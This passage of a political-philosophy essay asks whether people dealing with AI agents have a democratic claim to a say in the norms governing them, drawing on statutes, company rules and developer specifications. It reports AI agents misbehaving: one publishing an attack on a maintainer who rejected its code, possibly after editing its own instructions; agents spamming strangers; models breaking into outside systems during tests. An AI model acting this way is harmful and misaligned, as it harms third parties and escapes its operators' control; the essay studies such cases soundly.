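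Goodin and Arrhenius doubt that anyone can justify a threshold without appealing to how laws affect people. The threshold can't be a number of laws, because a legislature can put the same duties into one long act or twenty short ones. It can't be a proportion of laws either, because a few laws may carry the heaviest penalties or govern the things a person most wants to do. But a threshold based on how important the laws are to a person depends on how much they affect her.

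Andrić has a different objection to looking at the system as a whole. If a state binds someone by a single law and otherwise leaves her alone, she seems to deserve a say in that law. If a federal law exempts one member state, that state's citizens seem to have no claim to vote on it, even though most federal laws bind them. In both cases the ideal of self-government supports looking at the particular decision.

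For a statute, subjection to the legal system still seems the best answer to the sausage problem. Ana lives under her country's laws on work, tax and contract, so she should have a vote for the legislature that could regulate agents. But, like Chloe, she very likely has that vote already. This answer gives no claim to a vote to people abroad whom agents contact, and it helps little when a single developer writes the norm. Even if such a norm can bind people as a law does, Ana does not live under a whole system of that developer's rules.

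A simpler solution is to drop the word "only" from the principle, so that people whom a law does not bind may vote on it too. They might, however, outvote the people it does bind. Goodin and Arrhenius consider a reply that Goodin gave in defending the all-affected principle, that voters with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. But a norm on disclosure matters to Ana even if it does not bind her, so she would not vote at random. Dropping "only" also gives no reason to include Ana, although the principle would no longer exclude her.

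### Rules that one group borrows from another

Being bound by a rule may not be enough to give someone a claim against the people who made it. Andrić imagines two countries, Bureaucracia and Lazyland. Bureaucracia has detailed traffic laws, and Lazyland, to save itself the work of writing its own, passes a law making them valid there too. Bureaucracia is about to vote on a speed limit for its highways. The Lazylanders hate the idea, and the limit would bind them, so the all-subjected principle gives them a vote. Andrić thinks this is clearly wrong, because the Bureaucracians are only governing themselves. Similarly, a man who wants to buy a red hat need not first consult a neighbour who has decided to copy everything he buys.

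Arrhenius objected that the Lazylanders are bound only by their own law, and that Bureaucracia's law merely determines what theirs requires. Andrić answers that any lawyer in Lazyland would say that both laws are binding. He also doesn't think it helps to count only rules that bind people directly. A judge's sentence binds a convict only because another law gives the judge authority, yet the sentence still needs a democratic basis. Andrić then supposes that Bureaucracian police patrol Lazyland's highways by agreement and fine speeding drivers. Bureaucracia is then coercing the Lazylanders too, but they still have no claim to vote on its traffic laws. He concludes that neither being bound nor being coerced is quite the right test, though his later chapter in Bowman defends the principle in general terms and leaves the exact test open.

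The same could easily happen with norms for agents. Suppose Ben gets an agent of his own to sell his car, and the marketplace requires everyone who uses an agent there to follow the Personal Agent Protocol, including any later changes. The eight companies that develop the protocol could then say that Ben is like a Lazylander, and that any complaint he has is against the marketplace.

But Ben's case differs in two ways. The Lazylanders adopted the foreign law by their own vote and can repeal it, whereas the marketplace's managers adopted the protocol for Ben. And the Bureaucracians wrote their traffic laws for themselves, while the eight companies offer their standard to every company and every personal agent. People who write rules for others to adopt will find it much harder to claim that they are only governing themselves. Ben therefore has some claim against both the marketplace and the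 eight companies, but only because he now runs an agent. He would lose it if he went back to answering buyers himself.

### Decisions that bind nobody

Some of the most important decisions are not rules. Goodin and Arrhenius mention going to war, leaving a treaty and closing a border, all of which can be done without passing a law. People surely ought to have democratic control over these decisions for the same reasons they ought to have it over laws. This is partly why Goodin and Arrhenius suggest that being subject to a law is one way of being affected.

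Dev's trouble began with a decision of this kind. When the management company replaced its phone line with an agent, it left him with nobody else to call, but it did not order him to do anything. The later rule that he must send a photograph may bind him, or it may bind only the agent and the people who run it. If only those bound by a decision have a claim to a say in it, Dev might have a claim to a say in the photograph rule, but he has none in the decision to replace the phone line.

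## Whether norms for AI agents are rules that people can be subject to

Companies write most of the norms for agents, including the photograph rule. If the all-subjected principle covers only the laws of states, that rule gives Dev no claim even if it binds him. Whether he has a claim under the principle therefore depends largely on what counts as law. Beckman (2022), in *Three Conceptions of Law in Democratic Theory*, complains that democratic theorists have hardly examined this question. Most of them assume that law comes from the state and rests on coercion.

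### Three conceptions of law

On the first conception, law is the coercive order of a state. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin thought laws were commands, backed by threats, from a sovereign whom most people habitually obey. Beckman objects that a highway robber also backs his commands with threats. "Give me your money" is not a rule, because a rule also covers situations that have not come up yet. Austin can distinguish the state from the robber only by how widely and regularly people obey it.

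Hans Kelsen, a later legal theorist, took laws to be instructions that tell officials when to use force. On this view, the robber's demand is not law because the robber has no such instructions. But marriage law gives couples a power to marry without ordering them to do anything. And members of parliament have a legal duty to follow lawmaking procedures, though nobody can prosecute them for failing to. Beckman concludes that law need not be coercive. Coercion is also not unique to states, since employers discipline their staff and clubs expel members.

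He prefers the second conception, on which laws are the rules of an institutionalised normative system. Such a system needs rules of conduct, rules about how to make, change and abolish those rules, and somebody with the authority to settle what the rules require. The first two conditions come from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the third from Joseph Raz. The rules of an extinct legal system would no longer be law, even if scholars could reconstruct all of them, because no court would be left to decide what they meant. The system doesn't need anyone to enforce its rules.

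Many organisations meet these conditions. A housing association has an annual meeting with the final say on its rules, and a company has a chief executive. Even a gang of pirates would qualify if it had a way to revise its rules and settle arguments about them. Habits, conventions and mere instructions do not qualify. If the people subject to law should help make it, on this conception the all-subjected principle can apply to clubs and companies as well as states.

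The third conception counts any standard that a community treats as binding, including table manners. Beckman rejects the usual reason for leaving out these social norms, that nobody enforces them, because people can punish bad manners severely. Adam Smith thought other misfortunes were easy to bear compared with the contempt of mankind. Beckman instead excludes social norms because people can take part in a decision democratically only if there is a procedure, meaning rules about who decides and what counts as a decision. Etiquette develops without a procedure, so there is no decision to take part in. Dinner guests with clashing manners could agree on a procedure and vote on how to eat, but they would then have set up a small normative system, and the results would no longer be mere social norms.

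The etiquette of selling is changing in a similar way. How often a salesperson could write to somebody who did not reply used to be largely a matter of manners. When a company sets a limit for its AI agents, somebody chooses that limit and could have chosen another. Ana may have had a complaint about sales customs all along under the all-affected principle, but on Beckman's understanding of the all-subjected principle, nobody could claim a say in making those customs until somebody started making them.

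### Whether state law is special

One objection to extending the principle is that state law matters far more than the rules of a club. As Raz points out, states recognise no limit on what they may regulate, and they claim authority over every other organisation in their territory. States are also very hard to escape, whereas someone who dislikes a chess club's rules can find another club or stop playing.

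Beckman replies that we must know whether an organisation could be democratic before we can ask whether it should be. Whether it could be depends on the kind of thing it is, not on its importance. This is true, but it shows only that a housing association is the kind of thing that could be run democratically. A critic can agree and still hold that trivial rules give nobody a claim to a say. Beckman also considers a weaker view, that the demand for democracy grows with the importance of the rules, and his reply does not seem to refute it.

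Andreas Bengtson gives a reason, missing from Beckman's reply, for extending the principle beyond the state. He argued in 2022 that people should have a say in the rules they are subject to because self-government is valuable. Other people's rules can threaten self-government at work or at home as well as in a state, so he thinks it is arbitrary to apply the principle only to states. He accepts the surprising result that workplaces and families ought to be democratic. His view probably covers more cases than Beckman's test, which requires rules for making rules, since parents who make up rules as they go along have none.

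Many people will doubt the argument because of its result about families, but they can still think that some companies' rules matter enough to give the people subject to them a claim to a say. If the strength of that claim depends on how much of life the rules cover and how hard they are to escape, a large landlord's tenants would have a much stronger claim than a chess club's members.

Developers' norms may come to rank high too. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) predicts that AI will become a foundational technology, comparable to the basic infrastructure of the internet. If that is right, avoiding dealings with agents will be about as hard as avoiding email is now. Someone who uses an agent can at least switch to another developer's, but Ana can't choose which model writes to her.

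### Developer specifications

The *Model Spec* does quite well on Beckman's test. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from developers, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which the context of a conversation can override. (OpenAI uses "developers" to mean customers who build on its models, so most of them are deployers in the sense used here.) If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction.

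OpenAI also has a procedure for changing the text. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of people from different departments approves the final version. Outsiders' complaints may prompt a revision, but outsiders do not approve it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026. Root and system-level rules had equal authority until the first of these revisions put root rules higher, so the procedure can change the ranking itself.

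Interpretation of the Spec is less like a court's interpretation of law. The model has to interpret the text whenever it acts, and OpenAI instructs it to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter. The company's staff judge whether it did so correctly. If training has made the model behave inconsistently with the text, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the text. A council that found everyone driving at 40 in a 30 zone could likewise enforce the limit or raise it, but the driving would not be legal until new signs were up. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution that needs something like case law for unforeseen cases, but the company both drafts the text and settles disputes about it. That would be a serious flaw in a state, but Beckman's test does not require a separate court, and a chief executive's ruling is enough to meet it.

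The most recent revision leaves more to judgement. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* has OpenAI's summary of the changes made on October 29, 2026, which reorganised the text around five values:

- faithfulness to human intent
- harm minimisation
- honesty and transparency
- human agency
- care

OpenAI also clarified how the model should use its judgement in unfamiliar situations and dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. In March it had written that a good rule should let two readers agree on whether an answer clearly followed or broke it. Such agreement is harder to reach with values, but state law also has vague standards, such as reasonable care, and courts manage to apply them.

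Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models passes the test for much the same reasons. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic gives the document final authority over its other guidelines for Claude and keeps the power to revise it. The document relies mostly on explanation and judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions.

So developer specifications are law-like, but that does not mean counterparties are subject to them. Although much of the Spec consists of instructions to a model, OpenAI describes its primary audience as human. If software cannot be subject to norms, the Spec mainly binds OpenAI's own staff, who have to train and test models against it. Deployers follow separate usage policies. A root rule does not forbid a deployer from giving a bad instruction, because OpenAI instead trains the model to ignore it.

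Counterparties appear mostly as people an agent might harm or as sources of information. In the October 2025 version, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. If Ana replies "please stop writing" and the sales agent reads her email through a mail tool, the agent should take her request into account but does not have to obey it. OpenAI clarified in the same revision that a model may sometimes treat such output as having implicit authority, but only if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should similarly treat instructions from people who are not its principals as information.

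Dev's position is different because he types directly to the management company's agent. OpenAI counts people who chat with an online shop's service bot as users, so if the agent runs on an OpenAI model, Dev is a user too. His requests then carry some authority, but less than the management company's instructions, so he can't override the company's photograph rule. OpenAI gives deployers broad latitude partly because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose business in an open market, but Dev would have to move house to switch companies.

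The rules about honesty matter more to Ben. In March 2026, OpenAI described truthfulness as a default that people can override only by explicit instruction, within the limits of its hard rules. This suggests that a buyer might be able to instruct his agent to misstate his price limit, unless a hard rule, such as the one against breaking the law, prohibited it. Anthropic expects Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. This standard protects Ben better, but it does not bind him, just as a ban on insider dealing does not bind the people who would have lost money from it.

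Under the principles for agents that OpenAI added in September 2025, an agent should act within a scope it has agreed with its user, as a consultant does with a client. It should also limit the side effects of its actions and tell people about them. OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that may be impossible to reverse, so the agent should take extra care before writing to Ana. But the scope is agreed between the agent and its user, and Ana, the counterparty, has no part in that agreement.

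### Training and rule-following

One objection to calling any of this law is that a developer trains a model by adjusting it until it behaves as desired, so the model may no more obey rules than a car obeys the engineer who designed its brakes. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not fully match the Spec. Training may lag behind a revision, because the company usually writes the text to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. Such a model resembles a pupil who copies the right answer without following the rules of arithmetic.

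But Beckman's test is whether the people who run the system treat the text as a standard, and this objection is only about the model. If a stone fell upwards, physicists would have to revise the law of gravity, but when a model departs from the Spec, OpenAI can say that the model is wrong. It publishes the Spec partly so that outsiders can tell mistakes from intended behaviour. If OpenAI always rewrote the Spec to fit the model, the Spec would only describe the model and would no longer be a norm for anyone.

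The objection is stronger from a counterparty's side. An agent that will not record a fault without a photograph works like a turnstile. Dev can't break the rule and argue about the penalty afterwards, because without a photograph he doesn't get his boiler repaired. But most turnstiles are there to make it hard to disobey a rule that passengers must pay. Similarly, the management company has decided that tenants must send photographs.

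Sometimes there will be no such rule. Suppose a model has learned from its training data to write more curtly to people who make spelling mistakes, though nobody decided that it should and no text requires it. A counterparty may suffer from this habit, but it does not subject her to anyone's rule. She has a complaint about how the model affects her, and perhaps about discrimination, but the all-subjected principle does not cover it.

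### Deployers' instructions and terms

A sole trader who tells his agent to offer no more than $5,500 has given it an instruction, and Beckman does not count instructions as law. A large company is more likely to have rules about who may change an agent's instructions, and a manager who decides what those instructions mean. The same sentence in a prompt can therefore be law-like in one business and not in another. This is slightly awkward, because the sentence affects Ben the same way in both.

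OpenAI acts as a deployer when it runs agents for the public, and it has its own rule for their purchases. In November 2026 it introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay for things with the user's saved card. According to OpenAI's release notes, the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card before the agent pays. This rule is probably law-like, because OpenAI can change it and decide what counts as a review. It governs OpenAI's product and the cardholder, but contains no instructions for the merchant. OpenAI warns users that some websites may not support purchases by agents, and that an order they approve is not confirmed until the merchant confirms it.

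The merchant can stay outside the rules because a company's rules bind only those who join. Beckman describes clubs and companies as making rules for their members and employees. A chess club can forbid its members to play for money, but it can't forbid the people in the café next door. Likewise, the payroll company can regulate its agent and its staff, but not Ana. This objection doesn't refute Beckman's conception of law, but it explains why widening what counts as law brings in so few counterparties, since each new lawmaker has fairly few subjects.

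Some counterparties have joined, however. Suppose Dev's lease requires him to report faults by whatever procedure the management company sets. In that case, the company made the photograph rule under another rule, it decides whether a given photograph is good enough, and the lease binds Dev to comply. The photograph rule is therefore law-like, and Dev is subject to it. He agreed to let the company change the procedure, but that is a weak reason for denying him a say in the changes, because when he signed, the procedure was a phone call and he didn't know how the company would change it. If the lease has no such clause, the photograph is only something the agent asks for, and it is much less clear whether Dev is subject to a rule.

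### Platforms and protocols

The Personal Agent Protocol gives companies a power to set limits for visiting agents, so it resembles the law of marriage more than a criminal code. To pass Beckman's test, it would need a revision procedure and somebody to settle disputes about what it requires. The eight companies behind it presumably have some way of agreeing on changes. If they appointed nobody to interpret it, and each adopter read it in its own way, it would be closer to a convention.

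Counterparties are subject to protocol standards more often than to the other norms that companies write. A hotel that adopts a protocol is the counterparty of every personal agent that tries to book a room there, and it has to state its limits in the form the standard requires if it wants agents to follow them. On Bengtson's reasoning, the hotel's owners might have a claim to a say in the standard, even though they had no part in writing it. But these counterparties are businesses, and a private seller who answers messages himself has not adopted a protocol.

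Marketplace rules can also bind private sellers. Ben accepted the marketplace's terms when he advertised his car. If they require sellers to treat agents as they would human buyers, he is subject to a rule about agents in the ordinary sense. The marketplace can revise the rule, decide whether he has broken it and close his account. If the terms only require agents to identify themselves, they bind the buyer and Ben merely benefits. So even when all of a platform's rules are law-like, an agent's counterparties may be subject to only some of them.

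### Statutes

A statute is clearly law. In 2018, for example, California made it unlawful to use a bot online to deceive people in the state by misleading them about the bot's artificial identity in order to bring about a sale. The legislature can revise this law, the courts interpret it, and the state can enforce it, so it would meet Austin's and Kelsen's criteria as well as Beckman's.

The duty falls on whoever uses the bot. If Ben lived in California and a buyer's agent posed as a human to buy his car, the law would protect him but place no duty on him. As with other statutes, his claim to a vote would rest on living under the state's laws in general.

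A statute could also place duties on counterparties, as the Equality Act would if Loosemore's fears proved correct. But the duty to take an agent's call would fall on the restaurant, and the receptionist would have to take the call because her employer had told her to. If the employer made that rule under an established procedure, it is law-like by Beckman's test and she is subject to it. Bengtson would give her a say in it as a matter of workplace democracy. But her claim would be against the restaurant, and it would give her no say in how the agent behaves.

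## Emails, negotiations, purchases and gatekeepers tested against both principles

A restaurant that doesn't want its receptionist to take agents' calls may be able to stop them. Google phones businesses in most American states for people who want to book an appointment or check a price, and a business can opt out by changing a setting or by telling the caller to stop. Search Engine Journal notes that changing the setting is somewhat complicated because the business needs a verified profile. Neither method stops calls from Muse, and a restaurant that relies on phone bookings may not want to turn any caller away.

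Whether a person can leave matters under both principles. Under the all-affected principle, being able to leave limits how much she can lose from a bad norm. Under the all-subjected principle, it may mean that she never comes under the norm, like James's Zambian who never applies for a visa. So for each of the four people we can ask which interests a norm affects and how much, whether any rule requires her to do something, what happens if she refuses, and whether she can leave. The theorists do not discuss these cases, so the answers below are our own applications of their tests.

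### Ana's emails

Something close to Ana's case happened at Christmas 2025. A nonprofit called Sage runs AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue goals that people set for them. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), that week's goal was to do as many acts of kindness as possible and to get confirmation that people appreciated each one. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and educators, including Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Willison worked out from the project's logs that the agent found Pike's address by adding a few characters to the web address of a code change (*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, 2025).

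Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. He was probably right, but Pike wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. The time lost therefore doesn't fully measure how the emails affected him. Some of his anger was about the AI industry's spending and pollution, which Lagerspetz might set aside as a view about how other people should live. The rest was about a machine thanking him personally, which is his own business, just as Ana's inbox is hers.

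The email to Pike ended with a notice that AI Village publishes such conversations by default, and that he should not share anything private. Only this notice resembled a rule for him, but he would have broken no duty by ignoring it, and he could avoid the publicity by not replying. The email to Ana contains no such notice. It proposes a call on Thursday, and if she does nothing, she will only get another email.

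Ana can leave any of these conversations by deleting a message. Leaving the practice is much harder, because she would need an email address that strangers can't find, and a bookkeeper has to be reachable. A company that points out how quickly she can delete an email has shown that she can escape that email, but she is still exposed to the norm that lets agents send it.

The people who received the agents' emails at Christmas got the norm changed, although none of them had a formal right to a say. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, was among those who complained, and AI Village soon told its agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. The complaint was about the norm itself, since no rule had prohibited the agents from writing to strangers.

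But several of them were famous. Willison notes that AI Village's agents had earlier sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, most of them containing errors or inventions, and that this prompted no similar change of policy. One reason may be that the agents had made up most of the addresses, so few people could complain. Binksmith conceded that the policy should probably have changed when the agents first began emailing organisations. Ana is not famous, so she could not count on a complaint having the effect that van Rossum's did.

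More emails would strengthen Ana's claim under the all-affected principle, but she would have a claim under the all-subjected principle only if somebody placed a duty on her. A law might, for example, require everyone with a business email address to register whether they accept messages from agents. Registering might take her ten minutes, far less than the emails take in a year, but the legal duty to register would give her that claim.

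### What can follow a refusal

Scott Shambaugh faced worse consequences for refusing an agent than Ana does. He helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts in a blog entry that in February 2026 an AI agent submitted a small improvement to the code, Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent responded with a link to a post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

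In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. Part of the evidence, described in an earlier post on The Shamblog, is that the attack came eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that continued day and night.

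The operator, who came forward anonymously, denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. The agent's instructions were not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. It is hard to say whether the agent obeyed both when it attacked someone who had turned it down. The operator did not know when the line about standing down was added to the instructions, which the agent could edit. If the agent added it, no person decided on the instruction that probably did Shambaugh the most harm, and there was no decision in which he could have had a say.

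His reputation is a weightier interest than a minute of Ana's morning. But no rule required him to accept the code, and nobody coerced him by Abizadeh's definition, which requires a threat beforehand. The attack was a reprisal, and nobody had told him in advance what would happen if he refused.

Suppose coding agents often attacked maintainers who refused their code, and everybody knew it. Some maintainers would accept poor code to avoid an attack, much as if an agent had threatened them. Whether Abizadeh would call this coercion depends on whether an operator meant the attacks to deter refusals, and on whether the damage was bad enough to leave a maintainer without adequate options. Under the all-affected principle, maintainers would have a claim to a say in the rules for coding agents as soon as those rules made a real difference to their working lives, whatever operators intended.

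Shambaugh has called for rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their operators, and that make operators liable. Such rules would have helped him more than a say in any one developer's specification, because the agent's operator had switched between several companies' models, so no company could see everything the agent was doing.

Some outsiders never get the chance to refuse. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests, and judges that the models behaved badly. The organisations had no dealings with the models and no way to avoid them, but they were not subject to any norm, since nobody had required anything of them. Being unable to avoid an agent is therefore not enough to make someone subject to a rule. Those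 organisations mainly lacked protection from misbehaving agents.

### Ben's negotiation

How much Ben has at stake depends partly on how good the buyer's agent is, and two experiments have measured what a better agent is worth. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings in December 2025 without approving any deals. Each employee had $100 to spend. Four versions of the market ran at the same time. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees carried out the trades from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

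Anthropic compared items that sold in more than one market and estimated that Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling an item and paid $2.45 less when buying one. These gaps are roughly 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 for the same bicycle when Haiku was.

The employees hardly noticed the difference. On a seven-point fairness scale, with 4 in the middle, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. This matters for the all-affected principle because people can lose from a norm without being able to tell. If Ben had to prove that the agent had cost him money before anyone would listen to him, he would probably fail even if it had.

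Anthropic also found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to prices, after accounting for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. A norm against pushing too hard might therefore help Ben less than he would hope. But the participants were colleagues trading cheap things, and Anthropic did not test whether lying gets better prices.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain in simulation over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and property, with five different buyer budgets. When a weak model sold to a strong one, the price was 7% to 14% lower than when both sides used the strong model. A weak buyer facing a strong seller paid only 1% to 2% more. These figures come from the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The average price was over $1.4 million, so the figures mostly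 reflect expensive property and may be a poor guide to cheaper purchases, such as an ordinary car.

In the same experiment, some buying agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. Buyers therefore have a good reason to keep their budgets secret. Ben has little reason to complain that the agent won't tell him its limit, although he can still complain if it lies about it.

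In both experiments, agents bargained with other agents, using models that are now well behind the best. The results suggest that the quality of an agent can change a price by several per cent or more, but they do not show what a good agent would get from a human who answers his own messages.

If the agent says its limit is $5,500 when it is $6,000, the $500 Ben might lose is worth nearly four years of the emails Ana receives. So his interest in a rule on bluffing is not small, even if he sells a car only once every several years and the buyer never owed him the higher price.

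An honesty rule might also protect Ben less than it seems to. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 point that a bargainer can gain by sending an agent whose incentives differ from his own. A buyer who would pay $6,000 could give his agent a real limit of $5,500 and no power to raise it. The agent could then truthfully tell Ben the same limit that a lying agent would have claimed.

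One such agent need not worry Ben, because he can wait for another buyer. Waiting won't help if every buyer sends an agent and they all open about 20% below the asking price. *An Economy of AI Agents* also reports that independent AI agents have kept prices above the competitive level in repeated pricing games, without anyone arranging it. Those agents were setting sellers' prices, so it is a guess that buyers' agents would hold prices down in the same way. Agents can also search more easily than people, which might bring Ben more bidders. Either way, a norm for all buying agents would affect him much more than the conduct of one. He would still be free to refuse every offer, and no rule would require anything of him.

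### An identity check for sellers

An identity check shows more clearly where being affected turns into being subjected. Suppose the agent asks Ben for a copy of his driving licence and he declines. He loses almost nothing if the agent carries on bargaining, and only one buyer if it stops.

Now suppose the developers of buying agents make the licence check a default, so that nearly every agent stops bargaining with sellers who decline it. Ben may lose most of his buyers, which makes his claim under the all-affected principle much stronger. But he has no duty to show anyone his licence until the marketplace writes the check into its terms for sellers. On Beckman's conception of law, Ben is then subject to a rule, though someone who counts only state law would say he isn't until a statute requires the check.

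This distinction can look arbitrary. If the marketplace rarely enforces its terms, Ben may ignore them without consequence, yet the all-subjected principle would still give him a say in them. It would give him no say in a default that cut off most of his buyers, even though he could not ignore it.

Its defenders could reply that the default leaves something for Ben and the buyer to settle between them. A buyer who badly wants the hatchback can turn the check off or phone Ben himself. If the marketplace requires the check, no buyer can excuse Ben from it, because somebody else has decided for both of them. This seems to be a real difference, and it suggests that a practical test of whether someone is subject to a requirement is whether the person he is dealing with could waive it.

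The test also stops developers from avoiding Ben's claim by choosing where to put the requirement. If they made the check impossible to turn off, and buyers no longer shopped for themselves, no buyer could waive it. Ben would then face a rule for sellers, even though it appeared only in the settings of other people's agents. The test keeps the line in a sensible place, but we can't always find that line from the text of the norm alone. We also have to know how people use their agents.

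### Chloe's order

Suppose the restaurant group will pay Chloe $24 a bowl, or $7,200 for all 300. If she can borrow at 12% a year, waiting sixty days for payment instead of thirty costs her about $71. If no bank will lend to her, she may be unable to buy clay for her other customers. The same term that is a nuisance for one potter can therefore endanger another's business, and anyone applying a threshold under the all-affected principle would have to examine the potters' finances to distinguish the two cases.

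The evidence is mixed on whether Chloe's terms can be blamed on a clever purchasing agent. In *Project Deal* and in the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, better models got better prices for the people they represented. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply-chain bargaining, which is closer to Chloe's situation, and ran 240 negotiations for each model at each retail price. When the researchers tripled the margin that buyer and supplier had to divide, the buyer's share stayed fairly stable with the most advanced of three OpenAI models but grew with the two smaller ones. They concluded that a more capable buying agent does not necessarily get more for the buyer. Chloe's weakness probably comes more from the size of the order than from the agent's skill, and a human purchasing manager could take advantage of that size too.

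Before Chloe signs, no rule requires her to do anything, and if she refuses, she loses the order. Once she signs, the terms bind her, including the one about sending complaints through the agent. But she agreed to them, and agreeing to a contract normally takes the place of voting on its terms.

That answer depends on the terms staying the same. Suppose the contract obliges Chloe to follow the group's complaints procedure, including any later changes, and the group then adds an identity check. She is then subject to rules that someone else makes, and, as with Dev's lease, her signature is a weak reason for excluding her from the decision.

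It also matters whether she can bypass the agent by writing to the group's accounts department. If the agent is her only channel and it misfiles her complaint, she may have no remedy short of going to court. Agents that place orders do make mistakes. In a blog entry, Willison (2026) describes a live experiment in which an AI repeatedly emailed suppliers with the subject line "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change orders it had got wrong. He thinks people who run such experiments should have a human approve any action that affects outsiders.

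Being bound by the contract can help Chloe, because it binds the group too. If the group's agent wrote to cut the order to 200 bowls after she had fired all 300, she could point to the contract. Ana has nothing comparable when a sales agent wastes her time.

Chloe can turn down one restaurant group and survive on her other customers. If every restaurant used a purchasing agent with the same sixty-day terms, she could refuse them only by giving up her restaurant trade, so her consent would mean less. Wilson expects more and more customers to buy through agents, though he is writing about shoppers and doesn't discuss terms like these.

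This variation also exposes a weakness in the all-subjected principle. Potters who accept the terms become bound by them and might claim a say in later changes. But those who can't afford to wait sixty days never sign, so they are never bound and get no say, though they may well have lost the most. The all-affected principle would include them if they could show that the terms had kept them out.

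### Dev's repair

The photograph rule takes most tenants about a minute to follow, but a tenant who is blind, or whose phone has no working camera, may be left without heating. Such tenants have by far the strongest claim to a say under the all-affected principle. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone whose lease imposes the rule has much the same claim, because it binds them all alike. This gives tenants equal standing, but it doesn't ensure that the company hears from those the rule could really hurt.

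Dev can take a photograph, but he can't get his boiler repaired if he refuses, and he has nobody else to ask. Customers who dislike a company's AI agent can often buy from another company, but if Dev walked away, his flat would stay cold. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 American adults in which more than half said they would give an automated system only three minutes before walking away. More than half had tried to get around a chatbot, and only 13.6% trusted AI with a complex request. Parloa, a company that sells AI agents for customer service, commissioned the poll, which records what people say they would do and does not cover tenants.

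Changing one fact at a time shows which facts in Dev's case matter. Suppose the management company gave tenants a phone number answered by a person. Dev could then refuse the photograph and still get a repair. The demand for the photograph would become a request, and he would be affected only to the extent that callers waited longer than people who used the agent.

Suppose instead that the agent is still Dev's only channel, but his lease doesn't require him to follow the company's procedure. He then has no formal obligation to provide a photograph. By the waiver test, however, he is in much the same position, because the agent can't waive the requirement and he can't reach the landlord, who could. The lease clause makes it easier to prove that Dev is subject to the rule, but he may still be subject to it without the clause.

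Finally, suppose that every landlord in the city used the same system. Dev's lease would bind him no more than before, but the company could no longer tell him to live somewhere else if he disliked the rule, which was its best reason for ignoring his claim. A lack of exit strengthens a person's claim once a rule applies to him, even if it isn't enough to make him subject to the rule.

Dev's case also counts against the version of the all-affected principle based on actual effects. If the company reviews the photograph rule in December and keeps it, Dev has no claim to a say in the decision under that version, even if he has been cold for a month. Under Arrhenius's version, he has a claim whatever the company decides.

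### Verdicts

The verdicts depend on which norm we consider, so the table uses one norm for each person. Ana's is a law that limits follow-up emails from sales agents, and Ben's is a law on whether buying agents may lie about their price limits. Chloe's is the restaurant group's terms for suppliers, and Dev's is the management company's photograph rule. All four people live in the country where the norm applies, and none of them runs an agent. A "yes" means the person has some claim to a say, which may be much less than a vote.

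The versions differ most on Ana and Ben, who have a claim under most readings of the all-affected principle but only as possible deployers under the all-subjected principle. Dev has a strong claim under both principles unless only state law counts. Chloe's claim depends on her finances and her contract.

| Version of the principle | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected: actual effects | Only if the limit changes | Only if the law changes his price | Only if the terms change | Only if the rule changes |
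| Affected: difference between the options | Yes, a small claim | Yes, a moderate claim | Yes, a large claim if she can't borrow | Yes, a large claim |
| Affected: probable effects | Yes | Yes, while he is selling | Yes | Yes |
| Affected: possible effects | Yes, like almost everyone | Yes, like almost everyone | Yes, like almost everyone | Yes, like almost everyone |
| Affected: basic human rights at risk | No | No | Only if her livelihood is at risk | Probably |
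| Subjected: coercion | No | No | Only if refusing leaves her no adequate options | Possibly, but by a private company |
| Subjected: bound by state law, narrow reading | No | No | No, the terms are not a law | No, the rule is not a law |
| Subjected: bound by state law, mixed reading | Yes, as a possible deployer | Yes, as a possible deployer | No, the terms are not a law | No, the rule is not a law |
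| Subjected: bound by companies' rules too | No, unless she might run an agent | No, unless he might run an agent | Yes, once she signs terms the group can revise | Yes if his lease requires it, and arguably if not |

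## Whether the two principles are rivals, and whether domination is a third ground

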